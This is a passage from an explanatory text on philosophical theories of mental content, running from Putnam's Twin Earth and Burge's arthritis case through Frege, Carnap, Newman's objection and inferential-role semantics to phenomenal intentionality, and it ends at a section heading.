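Putnam supports step 3 by considering how people explain the word "water". Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that something is water if it is the same liquid as most of what people around her call "water". If the glass turns out to contain gin, she will withdraw the explanation. It may take scientists a long time to discover whether two samples are the same liquid. An English speaker who visited Twin Earth in 1750 would have called XYZ "water", but Putnam thinks she would have been mistaken.

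As University of Washington course notes point out, the argument depends on the intuition that XYZ is not water. One could deny this and hold that in 1750 "water" applied to any drinkable liquid that filled lakes, including both compounds, just as "jade" names two different minerals. Some words may work this way, but it is hard to believe that all of them do. Before modern chemistry, a goldsmith could worry that an alloy might pass every test he knew and still not be gold. His worry makes sense only if "gold" did not simply mean whatever passed those tests.

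Another objection is that human bodies contain water, so Oscar's twin could not be an exact physical copy. But Putnam has other examples. In one, people on Twin Earth make pots from molybdenum and call the metal "aluminium". A layperson on either planet could not tell the two metals apart, although a metallurgist easily could. Putnam also admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are the same, yet he still refers to elms when he says "elm".

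He can do so because of what he calls the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings or buy and sell gold, but only some need to know how to test it. The others use "gold" for the same metal because they can rely on the experts. Putnam compares such words to a steamship, which takes several people to operate, rather than to a hammer, which takes one.

The water and elm examples support different kinds of publicity. The water example depends on the environment Oscar shares with his neighbours, in particular the liquid in it, because there were no experts on the composition of water in 1750. Putnam's "elm" refers to elms because he is connected to people who can identify them. Both factors can apply at once. Ruth and Tomasz can both see the planet that Ruth's word "Venus" refers to, but Tomasz might mistake Jupiter for Venus, so he also depends on people like Ruth.

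Putnam's argument is about words, but it extends easily to beliefs. Oscar's belief that there is water in the lake is true only if the lake contains H₂O, while his twin's corresponding belief is true only if the lake contains XYZ. According to Egan's *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, Burge concludes from such cases that two people could differ in what they believe and desire even if they were alike in all their own states, described without mentioning what those states are about. This is a form of externalism, the view that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings or linguistic community.

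### Arthritis in the thigh

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) observes that some philosophers had long emphasised the individual thinker and others the social environment. In his best-known example, the individual and the physical surroundings stay the same, and only other people's use of a word changes.

A man has suffered from arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, including that it affects his wrists. He tells his doctor that it has now spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, the man gives up his belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

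Burge then imagines that the man has the same bodily history and the same experiences up to the appointment, but lives in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider class of rheumatoid ailments. These include the one in his thigh, so when he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is right. McKinsey, who calls the man Oscar, sets out the reasoning:

1. In the actual case, Oscar believes before the appointment that he has arthritis in his thigh.
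2. In the imagined case, he has no beliefs about arthritis, because his word stands for the wider class.
3. Oscar is internally the same in both cases until the doctor corrects him.
4. The only relevant difference is in his social and linguistic environment.
5. So the contents of his beliefs depend on that environment.

The best way to resist the argument is to deny step 1. Perhaps Oscar always had his own concept of a rheumatoid disease that can affect thighs as well as joints. Then his belief was true, and his only mistake was to think that "arthritis" was the right word for that disease. In that case, his internal states could settle what he believed.

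Oscar's reaction counts against this objection. If he had merely chosen the wrong word, he could have said "Whatever you call it, I still have it in my thigh." Instead, he starts to wonder what is wrong with him. Also, if he had his own concept, he and his doctor did not believe the same thing even when they agreed that he had arthritis in his wrists. If every gap in people's knowledge gave them different concepts, patients and doctors would rarely share a thought about an illness, and Ruth and Tomasz would rarely share one about planets.

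This does not settle the matter, because there are limits to how much someone can misunderstand a word and still use it with its usual meaning. If Oscar thought arthritis was a kind of fruit and said he had eaten some for breakfast, it would be odd to say he believed he had eaten arthritis. Burge's argument requires only that Oscar's actual misunderstanding is within these limits, and it probably is, because Oscar accepts that his doctor knows better than he does what arthritis is.

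In this example, publicity takes the form of deference. Oscar can think about arthritis even though he only partly understands it, because he uses the word as a member of a community and is willing to accept correction. The example does not show that every concept works this way, since a speaker who invents a word for a game played alone has nobody to defer to.

### A content that stays inside the head

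Many philosophers accept these examples but think that Oscar and his Twin Earth counterpart still have something in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines narrow content as content that, unlike broad content, does not depend on a person's environment. Philosophers dispute whether narrow content exists and, if it does, how it relates to what we ordinarily call content.

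Descartes's *Meditations* offers an intuitive case for this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, as Descartes argued, it seems conceivable that all our beliefs could be just as they are even if the world were nothing like we think it is. Behaviour provides another reason. When Oscar and his twin are thirsty, each walks to the tap and fills a glass. It seems natural to explain both actions by a belief the two share, and the difference between H₂O and XYZ seems to play no part in causing them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* reports that externalism faces problems with such explanations, although externalists have replied to them, and that David Chalmers and Gabriel Segal have developed versions of narrow content meant to avoid the usual objections.

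One way to understand narrow content is to compare "water" with "I". If Oscar and his twin both think "I have a headache", each thinks about himself, but both follow the rule that "I" refers to whoever is thinking. As Matail explains, David Kaplan called this part of a word's meaning its "character", and it determines what the word refers to in each context. Similarly, the narrow content of "water" could be a rule that assigns H₂O to the word on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. The twins would share this rule, but their words would refer to different substances because their environments differ.

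Putnam thought that "water" has an unnoticed element of this kind, because it refers to the same liquid as the stuff *around here*. But he did not think that the twins' words have the same meaning. Suppose the inhabitants of Twin Earth gradually came to pronounce their word "quaxel". A change in pronunciation does not change a word's meaning, so if the twins' words had the same meaning, "water" and "quaxel" would too. Putnam found this highly counterintuitive, because they would be names of different liquids.

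A shared rule also cannot play the role Frege gave to thoughts, because it isn't true or false until we specify the planet. Suppose XYZ contains no hydrogen. If Oscar and his twin both say "Water contains hydrogen", Oscar is right and his twin is wrong, even though they share the rule. When two people disagree, one accepts and the other rejects something that is true or false, so they cannot be disagreeing about a narrow content of this kind. Such a content may explain why the twins act alike, but not how Ruth and Tomasz can contradict each other about Venus.

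A defender could instead identify narrow contents with descriptions. For Putnam's "elm", the description might be "the kind of tree that people around me call 'elm'". But then his belief that elms are tall would be partly about an English word, and a German speaker who had never heard the word could not share it. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue that every version of the view that narrow content exists is either false or pointless. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content’s "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, praise their rigour and call their thesis bold. The more cautious conclusion is that a narrow content may be useful to psychologists without being a thought that can be true or false.

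### The disagreement with Frege

Frege and the externalists agree that the contents of thoughts are not private ideas. They disagree about how a thinker comes to have one content rather than another. For Frege, a word's sense determines its reference, so anyone who grasps the sense of "water" thinks about whatever that sense presents. Putnam argues that this commits Frege to the view that inner states settle reference. Senses may be abstract and available to everyone, but grasping one is an act of an individual mind. If two people are in the same psychological state, they grasp the same sense, and so they refer to the same thing. The Twin Earth example is meant to show that two people in the same psychological state can refer to different things.

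Putnam also replies that Frege's argument rules out only particular mental items, not types of inner state that many people can share. He therefore thinks the choice between abstract senses and psychological states matters less than Frege supposed. But he argues that even a shared type of inner state does not determine what people's words refer to.

Frege might reject this interpretation. He took grasping to relate a thinker to something outside the mind, and he never said that a person's inner states alone determine which thought the person grasps. He could therefore say that Oscar and his twin grasp different senses because they live among different liquids. Burge's view is similar. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he finds Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head" misleading. He thinks the twins' thoughts differ in sense, so what is in their heads differs too,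 but the outside world partly makes each thought the kind of thought it is. Similarly, a banknote may be in someone's purse, but it is genuine because a central bank issued it.

This would preserve Frege's principle that sense determines reference, but it would weaken his connection between thoughts and reasoning. Suppose someone secretly moves Oscar to Twin Earth, and he lives there long enough that his word "water" refers to XYZ when he talks about what he drinks but still refers to H₂O when he remembers his childhood. He reasons, "I swam in water as a child. I am drinking water now. So I am drinking the same liquid I swam in." Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, but no amount of reflection would show him his mistake. Frege's test for different senses relied on what a rational person could accept and reject, but Oscar is rational and still cannot tell that "water" has two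 senses in his own reasoning.

An externalist can accept this result and point out that Oscar still knows what he is thinking in one respect. When he thinks "I am thinking that water is cold", the word "water" has the same content as in the thought he is describing. But he cannot compare that content with the one he had as a child unless he learns about his journey. The example is also a problem for attempts to identify contents by the inferences people draw. Before the move, Oscar and his twin would have drawn matching inferences with the word "water", although one of them was thinking about H₂O and the other about XYZ.

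## Whether structure alone can fix a content

Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth draw matching inferences with the word "water", although they are thinking about different liquids. This is a problem for *structural individuation*, the view that a content is fixed by its relations to other contents: what it follows from, what follows from it and what it excludes. The view is attractive because more than one person can learn these relations. Ruth cannot show Tomasz her impression of red, but she can teach him that whatever is red is coloured, and that nothing is both red and green all over.

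Numbers are the easiest case. In *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (*The Foundations of Arithmetic*), Frege (1884) followed Leibniz in defining each number from the one before it, so that 2 is 1 and 1, 3 is 2 and 1, and so on. Nobody can picture 437,986 dots, but these definitions give that number a place in the series. Together with the law that *a* + (*b* + *c*) = (*a* + *b*) + *c*, the definitions are enough to prove any sum of particular numbers.

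### Contents with the same consequences

Frege used consequences to identify contents in his *Begriffsschrift* of 1879, part of which appears in *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (1952). He wrote that two judgements have the same "conceptual content" if whatever follows from one of them, combined with any other judgements, also follows from the other combined with those same judgements. In his example, "the Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" has the same conceptual content as its passive counterpart.

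The test correctly separates the contents of "The Morning Star is a planet" and "The Evening Star is a planet", because the two have different consequences when combined with other judgements. Given the premise that every planet orbits the Sun, the first implies that the Morning Star orbits the Sun. The second implies this only with the added premise that the Morning Star and the Evening Star are the same body.

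Frege's notation recorded only what affects inference. It had no way to distinguish "and" from "but", because "but" adds only a hint that what comes next is unexpected. He imagined a language whose only predicate is "is a fact", in which people would report Archimedes' death by saying "The violent death of Archimedes at the capture of Syracuse is a fact". Its grammar would be very different from ours, but people could draw the same conclusions in it.

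If only the laws of logic count, the test is too coarse to distinguish some thoughts with different contents. "Either Venus is a planet or it is not" is about Venus and "Either Mars is red or it is not" is about Mars, but the same conclusions follow from each, because neither adds anything to any set of premises.

In 1906 Frege proposed a test for whether two sentences express the same thought, which asks whether anyone who accepts one must immediately accept the other. This test depends on what people recognise, which seems odd for an opponent of psychologism. In a letter to Husserl that December, he gave a version that doesn't mention people. Two sentences express the same thought if logic alone can show that supposing either one true and the other false leads to a contradiction. Sander (2016) argues in *Freges Kriterien der Sinngleichheit* that the logical test was Frege's official one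 and that the psychological versions only illustrate it.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose it takes forty pages of pure logic to prove that two sentences are equivalent. The sentences express one thought by the logical test, but two by the psychological test, because a careful reader who has not seen the proof could accept one and doubt the other. Frege distinguished senses to explain how "The Morning Star is the Evening Star" could be informative, and a proof that the two sentences are equivalent can be informative in the same way. That is a reason to prefer the psychological test, whatever Frege's official view was.

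The psychological test would wrongly count "7 = 7" and "8 = 8" as the same thought, because anyone who understands them must immediately accept both. Frege therefore set aside sentences containing anything self-evident. Textor (2018), in *Frege's recognition criterion for thoughts and its problems*, argues that the test gives wrong results without such restrictions and no longer serves Frege's purpose with them.

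Even a perfect test for whether two sentences express the same thought would not establish structural individuation. Fingerprints are a good way to tell whether two sightings were of the same person, but they don't make anyone the person they are. Similarly, Frege could say that two sentences have the same consequences because they express the same thought, whereas a structuralist says that they express the same thought because they have the same consequences.

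### Words in the context of sentences

Frege came closer to the structuralist's order of explanation with what philosophers now call the context principle. In the introduction to *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik*, he resolved to ask for a word's meaning only in the context of a sentence. He warned that anyone who ignores this rule is almost forced to look for the meaning in mental images or acts of the individual mind.

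A writer named Stricker reported that when he heard the word "hundred", he pictured only the sign 100. Others might picture the letter C. Frege thought such images were as incidental to the number as a blackboard and a piece of chalk. They play no part in explaining what "hundred" contributes to a sentence such as "A hundred is ten times ten".

Frege kept to this order of explanation late in life. In notes from 1919, excerpted in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, he explains that he begins with whole thoughts, because only they can be true or false, and reaches their parts by analysis rather than building thoughts out of concepts.

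Frege's principle connects a word with the sentences that contain it. A structuralist has to add that a sentence has its content only in the context of further sentences. This is a natural step, because we find out what "hundred" contributes by comparing many sentences that contain it and seeing what follows from them, but Frege's principle does not require it.

### Two beings who see points as planes

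Frege draws one argument for the importance of structure from projective geometry, which studies the properties of figures that survive projection. When a lamp shines through a drawing onto a slanted wall, straight lines stay straight and still meet at the corresponding points, but lengths and angles change. Projective geometers also treat parallel lines as meeting at a "point at infinity", and parallel planes as meeting in a "line at infinity", so they need no exceptions for parallels.

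In three-dimensional projective geometry, every theorem has a dual. To find it, one exchanges "point" and "plane" throughout, and adjusts phrases such as "lies in" and "passes through" to fit. The proof changes in the same way:

| Theorem and proof | Dual theorem and proof |
|---|---|
| A line and a point not on it lie in exactly one plane. | A line and a plane not containing it meet in exactly one point. |
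| Choose two points on the line. Together with the given point, they make three points that are not all on one line. | Choose two planes through the line. Together with the given plane, they make three planes that do not all share one line. |
| Three such points lie in exactly one plane. | Three such planes meet in exactly one point. |
| That plane contains two points of the line, so it contains the whole line. | That point is in two planes through the line, so it is on the line. |

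Frege imagined two rational beings who can intuit only projective properties. One sees a plane where the other sees a point, and one sees the line joining two points where the other sees the line in which two planes cross. They could discuss geometry without ever noticing the difference, because they would agree on every theorem. Frege concluded that the word "point" means something objective for both of them, but that its meaning cannot include what is peculiar to either one's intuition. On his view, what is objective in space is what obeys laws and what people can judge and put into words.

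The two beings in the example might use their words in either of two ways. Suppose a certain thing looks like a plane to one and like a point to the other. They might both call it a "plane", having learned the word from each other. Then they talk about the same things and differ only in how those things appear to them, which is what Frege needs. Or each might name the thing by its appearance, so that one calls it a "plane" and the other a "point". They would still agree on every theorem, since the theorems are general and are not about that particular thing, but they would use the word "point" for different things.

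The beings would agree about all the theorems whether or not they were thinking about the same things, so their agreement can't settle whether they are. They could easily find out if one of them pointed at the thing and named it, but pointing is not a relation between theorems. The example is therefore strong evidence that private intuition does not matter to geometry, and also evidence that geometrical structure does not determine which things a geometer is thinking about.

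A structuralist might reply that Frege chose an unusually symmetrical subject. In ordinary Euclidean geometry, any two points lie on a common line, but two parallel planes have no line in common. Exchanging "point" and "plane" would therefore make the claim about points false, and the beings would notice. Perhaps every item in a structure with no such symmetries has a unique position.

### A map without names

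Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, made that claim about science as a whole in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (*The Logical Structure of the World*, 1928). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the book outlines a system of definitions that would translate every sentence into one containing only primitive predicates, logical operators and variables. Carnap hoped to go further and identify individual things by their positions in a network of relations.

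He illustrated this with a map of the railways of Europe and Asia. The map distorts distances and directions, has no names, and shows only which stations are directly connected. To work out which dot is which, a reader can start with the junctions where the most lines meet. Suppose there are twenty such junctions with eight lines each. The reader counts the stops along each line to the next junction, and it is unlikely that any two of the twenty will match in all eight numbers. Once these junctions are named, their neighbours are easier to identify, and so on across the map.

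If two dots still have exactly matching positions, Carnap's map-reader adds another relation, such as which towns are connected by telephone. Carnap held that if the two towns are alike in every relation known to science, science cannot distinguish them.

This last claim is doubtful. The number −1 has two square roots, *i* and −*i*, and swapping them throughout leaves every algebraic truth about complex numbers intact. They are still different numbers, and a mathematician who treated them as the same would get wrong answers. A structure can thus require two different items without providing any way to say which is which.

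Carnap's method works for most of the map, though, because the map-reader already knows that the lines stand for *railway connections* and can go and look at railways. Without this knowledge, the same pattern of dots and lines might represent friendships in a village or pipes in a factory. The question is whether a purely structural theory is entitled to assume this knowledge.

### Newman's objection

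In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued against Bertrand Russell's purely structural theory of our knowledge of the physical world. Russell had written the year before that we can validly infer only the world's structure from our perceptions. Newman replied with a simple theorem, which *Is Structure Not Enough* quotes. For any collection of things and any structure, there is a system of relations among the things that has that structure, provided that the collection has the right number of members.

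Three objects and one relation are enough to show why. Suppose somebody claims to have discovered this about the contents of a cupboard:

*There are three things and a relation R such that the first has R to the second, the second has R to the third, the first has R to the third, and R holds in no other case.*

Suppose a cupboard contains a spoon, a teapot and a candle. Let R be the relation that holds between the spoon and the teapot, the teapot and the candle, and the spoon and the candle, and nowhere else. R counts as a relation because, in logic, a relation is just a collection of ordered pairs. R also has the structure of a ranking, so the claim that some relation ranks the three objects is true.

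Now suppose a rival claims that the cupboard has the structure of a loop, in which the first thing has R to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. This is also true, because we can list those three pairs instead. Three things form nine ordered pairs, counting pairs of a thing with itself, and each pair may be in the relation or out of it. That makes 2⁹ = 512 relations among the spoon, the teapot and the candle, and every possible structure for one relation among three things is the structure of at least one of these relations. Both claims are therefore true of any cupboard with three things in it, and the number of things is all we would need to open the door to check.

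Readers usually think Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman of 24 April 1928. In *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, Landini argues that the published text is missing a crucial "not", and that restoring it changes our understanding of how Russell saw the challenge, but the theorem is correct on either reading.

The force of Newman's objection depends on how one states the structural claim. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz 2017) distinguishes two readings. On the first, we know only that there are *some* relations that fit the theory, which means we know only how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations that the things actually have, which is far from trivial. For example, "Some relation ranks these three things" is true of any three things, but "The relation *heavier than* ranks these three things"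 is false if the spoon and the candle weigh the same.

Newman's objection does not defeat all of structural individuation when it is applied to thought. A structuralist about thought specifies the relation among contents as inference, and it is a substantial fact that "This is red" follows from "This is scarlet" and not the other way round. A network of inferences can therefore distinguish its members from one another, except where the network is symmetric. But this does not show that the network determines what its members are *about*. "Scarlet", "red" and "coloured" form the same kind of chain as "poodle", "dog" and "animal", so the chain's structure alone does not settle whether its members are about colours or animals. A bigger network would rule out some such interpretations, but as long as a network can be true of one collection of things, Newman's method of listing pairs can make it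 true of any other collection of the same size.

### Natural relations and anchored words

One way to avoid this result is to admit only some relations. Being heavier than something is a real way for two things to be related, whereas the relation that holds between the spoon and the teapot, the teapot and the candle, and the spoon and the candle is an arbitrary list. Carnap had used a similar distinction when he relied on "founded" relations, which *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* (2019) describes as real, physical relations that people can experience. In *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*, MacBride (2021) sees a similarity to the natural properties that David Lewis relied on, and reports that Lewis counted "the metaphysician Carnap" among his intellectual ancestors.

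The restriction to natural relations rules out lists, but it may leave more than one relation. The candle may be both heavier and warmer than the teapot, and the teapot both heavier and warmer than the spoon. Both relations are natural, and both rank the three objects in the same order. Many of the things people think about are also not very natural. Ruth can think that one colleague owes another a lunch, although that relation plays no role in physics.

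Putnam objected that "Only natural relations count" is one more sentence, and someone could reinterpret the word "natural" as freely as any other. Lewis answered that the restriction does not depend on anyone stating it, because some relations are more natural than others whatever people say, and this fact itself makes them easier to refer to. His answer is hard to refute, but it gives up the claim that structure is enough. Structure does not determine whether a relation is natural, since a list of pairs and the relation *heavier than* can have exactly the same structure.

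The other reply is to anchor some words in the world. If people use scales to settle which things are heavier, "heavier" can no longer be reinterpreted arbitrarily. Frege's two beings could anchor "point" by pointing, and Carnap's map-reader could anchor a dot by getting off the train there and reading the sign. Anchoring one dot is sometimes enough to remove a symmetry from a whole map.

Anchoring helps most with what people can observe. Suppose a theory holds that invisible particles called zeds, which come in two kinds, produce the clicks of a certain counter. The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to replace the unanchored words in such a theory with variables. The theory then becomes, roughly, the claim that there are *some* kinds of thing and *some* relation such that each click has that relation to a thing of one of those kinds. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism,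 II* (2013) states the result that a sentence of this type is true if and only if the theory has a model that is right about everything observable and contains a suitable number of unobservable things. Newman's conclusion therefore applies again to the zeds, because if there are enough unobservable things of any sort, we can pair them with the clicks by listing the pairs.

The outcome is different if the anchored words include a relation that also applies to unobserved things. People learn what "produces" means from cases such as stones breaking windows. If it means the same when they apply it to zeds, the zeds must really produce the clicks, and a list of pairs is not enough. Much therefore depends on whether words learned from observed things keep their meaning when applied to unobserved ones. Common sense suggests that they often do. People don't think "smaller than" changes its meaning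 when the smaller thing is too small to see.

### What "scarlet" commits a speaker to

The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom built anchors of this kind into a theory of meaning. On their view, a sentence gets its content from its *inferential role*. Someone who says "This is scarlet" may infer "This is red", and then "This is coloured". The claim also excludes "This is green all over". Sellars insisted that the step from "scarlet" to "red" is good without the unspoken premise that all scarlet things are red. Nor does the step depend on logical form, because "This is scarlet, so this is green" has the same form and is a bad inference. Part of knowing what "scarlet" means is knowing which of these steps to take.

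Brandom explains such steps in terms of what speakers owe one another. When Tomasz calls a scarf scarlet, he commits himself to its being coloured and loses any entitlement to call it green. If his teacher asks why he thinks the scarf is coloured, he can give as his reason that it is scarlet. A parrot could learn to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, perhaps as reliably as Tomasz. But it would not treat the squawk as a reason for anything, or as ruled out by "That's green", so Brandom denies that it has the concept of red.

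Sellars recognised that the role includes moves into and out of language as well as inferences between sentences. When Tomasz sees a postbox and says "That's red", he makes an entry move, from perception to a sentence. When he concludes "I shall post the letter in that red box" and does so, he makes an exit move, from a sentence to an action. These moves distinguish "scarlet", "red" and "coloured" from "poodle", "dog" and "animal", even though both chains of inference have the same structure, because people say "scarlet" when they see postboxes, not when they see poodles.

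Perception can connect thought to the world without contributing a private sensation to the meaning. Frege's example in *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* is a colour-blind man who can talk about red and green although he cannot tell them apart by his sensations. He relies on the distinctions other people draw, or perhaps on a physical experiment. Frege also noted that people who see snow in coloured light may say that it looks red now but is white. To say this, they must know something about how lighting affects appearances, so even a simple report of colour depends on what else the speaker is ready to infer.

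Inferential role is no longer structure alone once it includes entry and exit moves. Brandom accepts this. He calls the view that inferences between sentences are enough by themselves "hyperinferentialism", and rejects it for words like "red". The view is more plausible for logical words. To understand "and", it seems enough to know that *A* and *B* together yield "*A* and *B*", and that "*A* and *B*" yields each of them. But not every set of rules gives a logical word a meaning. The logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", with one rule allowing a step from *A* to "*A* tonk *B*" and another from "*A* tonk *B*" to *B*. Anyone who adopted both rules could infer "The Moon is cheese" from "Venus is a planet". Nuel Belnap replied that rules for a new word should not let people prove anything new in the language they had before, a condition that "and" meets and "tonk" does not. This condition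 is itself structural, so a hyperinferentialist about logic can use it to exclude "tonk", but must then admit that some inferential roles do not provide a meaning.

### If no two people draw all the same inferences

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed the best-known objection to inferential role. Their book *Holism* (1992) concerns the view that a sentence has its content only as part of a whole system. The objection can be put as follows:

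1. The content of a sentence, as a speaker uses it, depends on the inferences that the speaker accepts.
2. There is no principled way to separate the inferences that matter to content from the rest.
3. So if some of the inferences matter, they all do.
4. No two speakers accept all the same inferences.
5. So no two speakers share a content.

Step 4 is hard to dispute. From "That is Venus", Ruth infers that what she is looking at has a surface hot enough to melt lead. Tomasz does not, because nobody has told him. Step 2 rests on an argument that W. V. Quine made famous in 1951. Philosophers had tried to separate sentences that are true because of what their words mean from sentences that are true because of how the world is, and Quine argued that none had explained the difference.

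This conclusion would be awkward for anyone who appealed to inferences because they are public. If the objection is sound, Ruth and Tomasz each have a private Pythagorean theorem, which is what Frege said would follow if thoughts were ideas. The content of Ruth's own thoughts would also change over time. If she learns on Wednesday that Venus has no moon, she accepts new inferences about Venus, and so can no longer reject exactly what she believed on Tuesday.

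Fodor and Lepore also argued from how words combine. Anyone who understands "brown" and "cow" can understand "brown cow". But someone might believe that brown cows are dangerous without believing that brown things or cows in general are. The inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" would then be part of the phrase's role, but could not come from the roles of its words. Meanings therefore can't be roles if the meaning of a phrase depends in a regular way on the meanings of its words and its role does not depend that way on their roles.

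The most direct answer to both arguments is to reject step 2 and count only *core* inferences as part of meaning. The inference from "scarlet" to "red" would count, while the inference from "Venus" to "hot enough to melt lead" would be a belief about the planet. Ruth and Tomasz could then share the core. The inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" would fall outside the core, so it would not cause a problem for combining words.

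The appeal to core inferences works well for "and", for numerals and perhaps for "scarlet", but less well for words that people use to investigate the world. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. If the inference from "Pluto" to "planet" had been part of the core, astronomers started using different concepts rather than changing their minds about Pluto. Frege thought some changes are like this. He wrote that if people drew the boundaries of the North Sea differently, a true content about its size would not become false, because they would merely have replaced it with another content. It is not obvious which description is right for Pluto, and a theory of core inferences ought to settle the question. Burge's patient challenges the theory more directly. He rejects the claim that arthritis affects only joints, which looks as central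 to "arthritis" as any claim could be, yet there is good reason to say that he has beliefs about arthritis.

Others keep step 2 and argue that people need only similar contents, not identical ones. Ruth's network of inferences about Venus overlaps with Tomasz's, and the overlap might be enough for them to teach and contradict each other. Fodor and Lepore object that this assumes the sameness of meaning it was meant to replace. Ruth and Tomasz both accept the step from "Venus" to "planet" only if they mean the same by "planet", and if they mean only something similar, defenders have to explain that similarity too. A defender can escape the circle by comparing the shapes of the two networks together with their points of contact with the world, such as what each person says when Venus is in view, but then the similarity view also needs anchors.

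An account that relies on similarity must also accept that small differences add up. Suppose there are eleven speakers in a row, each of whom accepts ten inferences with a certain word. Each speaker after the first keeps nine of the previous speaker's inferences and replaces one that came from the first speaker with a new one. Neighbours understand one another almost perfectly, but the eleventh speaker has no inference in common with the first, so there is no single thought that all eleven share. This may not matter in everyday conversation. It matters more for a proof that one generation of mathematicians hands on to the next, although mathematicians keep such drift small partly by checking each other's work.

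Brandom changes step 1. On his view, a content depends on the inferences that are *correct*, not on those a particular speaker happens to accept. Tomasz may never have heard that scarlet is a kind of red, but if he calls the scarf scarlet, he has still committed himself to its being red, just as someone who signs a contract is bound by the clauses he did not read. He and Ruth can therefore share a content despite their different beliefs. The patient's case also makes sense, because by using the word "arthritis" he makes himself answerable to a standard that his doctor knows better than he does.

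This is the most promising of the three replies, because it explains how people can share a content that they understand to different degrees. But it requires a fact about which inferences are correct, and Kripke's sceptic can ask what makes them correct. Brandom also holds that speakers work out one another's commitments using their own beliefs, so Ruth and Tomasz may keep different accounts of what follows from a claim. He thinks communication consists more in moving between these accounts than in sharing a single content.

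Ava's case shows why it is hard to choose the norms. Because the Morning Star is the Evening Star, inferring "The Evening Star is bright" from "The Morning Star is bright" never leads from a truth to a falsehood. If that makes the inference correct in the sense that matters, the two names have the same role, and Ava's two thoughts are the same thought. If it does not, we must distinguish inferences that are correct because of what the words mean from those that are correct only because of what astronomers have discovered, and Quine challenged that distinction.

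## Whether content depends on conscious experience

Ava can distinguish her thought that the Morning Star is bright from her thought that the Evening Star is bright without working out what follows from each. Some philosophers think she can do this because the two thoughts are different experiences. They use the term *phenomenal intentionality* for the aboutness that a state has because of what it is like to be in it.

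According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), most defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that every state with content either is a conscious experience or gets its content at least partly from conscious experiences. Content psychologism makes the stronger claim that a thought's content consists in features of the thinker's experience.

### The experience of understanding

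Galen Strawson imagines two people listening to the same news broadcast in French, one who speaks only French and one who speaks only English. Their experiences are very different. Strawson argues that sounds and mental images cannot explain the whole difference, so there must also be an experience of understanding.

Uriah Kriegel argues that the experience of understanding a sentence varies with its content and is not just a general sense of following what someone says. He imagines two languages whose words happen to look and sound alike. The same passage is a report of a distant war in one language and a bedtime story in the other, and speakers of the two languages would have different experiences on hearing it. Terence Horgan and John Tienson use the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which may be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. A reader can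 switch between these meanings while the words stay the same, and Horgan and Tienson think the reader's experience changes too.

Critics often agree that the experience changes, but they attribute this to images and feelings. The reader might picture a long train journey and then a crowded spare room. In Strawson's example, even the sounds may seem different to the two listeners, because people who know French hear separate words where others hear a continuous stream.

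Angela Mendelovici devised an example to rule out such explanations. A chiliagon has a thousand sides and a megagon has a million, but both look like circles. Suppose Tomasz wrongly believes that "megagon" means a thousand-sided figure. He looks at a chiliagon, Ruth looks at a megagon, and each thinks "That is a megagon". Their words and images match, so any difference between their experiences must come from what they are thinking. But because of this match, it is no longer obvious that their experiences differ, and nobody has both experiences to compare them.

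Sudden realisations are better evidence. Charles Siewert describes a friend asking him, "Did you bring the book?" He is confused for a moment, then realises which book she means. He thinks this can happen without words or images. Robert Wilson reports contrary evidence from an experiment on himself. He thought that George Bush was President while imagining one of Bush's speeches, took a short break, and then had the same thought without noticing any distinctive experience. Siewert's example, like Husserl's report of reading a theorem about equations, gives some support to the view that people can consciously understand something without relevant images, but much less to the view that every content has its own experience.

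### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit. Quine used this fact to argue that observing when people say a word like "rabbit" does not settle which of the two they mean. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality have turned his example into an argument for their view:

1. When Ruth thinks that there is a rabbit on the lawn, she is definitely thinking about a rabbit and not about undetached rabbit parts.
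2. Her behaviour, her brain and her causal connections with rabbits are compatible with either interpretation.
3. So something else makes her thought definite.
4. The best candidate is her experience, because thinking about a rabbit is different, for her, from thinking about rabbit parts.

The same reasoning applies to Kripke's sceptic. Tomasz's past answers and dispositions did not seem to settle whether he meant "plus" or "quus", but he has no doubt about what he means.

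Step 2 commits the argument to dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical world. If all the physical facts leave the content of Ruth's thought open, and her experience settles it, then the physical facts do not settle what her experience is. People can believe in phenomenal intentionality without being dualists, but then they cannot use this argument. Someone who thinks the mind is physical will reject step 2 or, like Quine, doubt that thoughts are as definite as they seem.

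Step 4 is also open to question. Kripke's sceptic had already considered a special feeling of adding, and could reinterpret that too. An experience that lasts a second would have to settle the right answer for infinitely many pairs of numbers. Defenders can reply that the experience is one of thinking about addition, not just a feeling that accompanies the thought, so it needs no interpretation. That may be true, but it does not explain how an experience comes to be about addition. The argument is better at showing that rival theories leave content unexplained than at explaining it.

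### Pitt's answer to Frege

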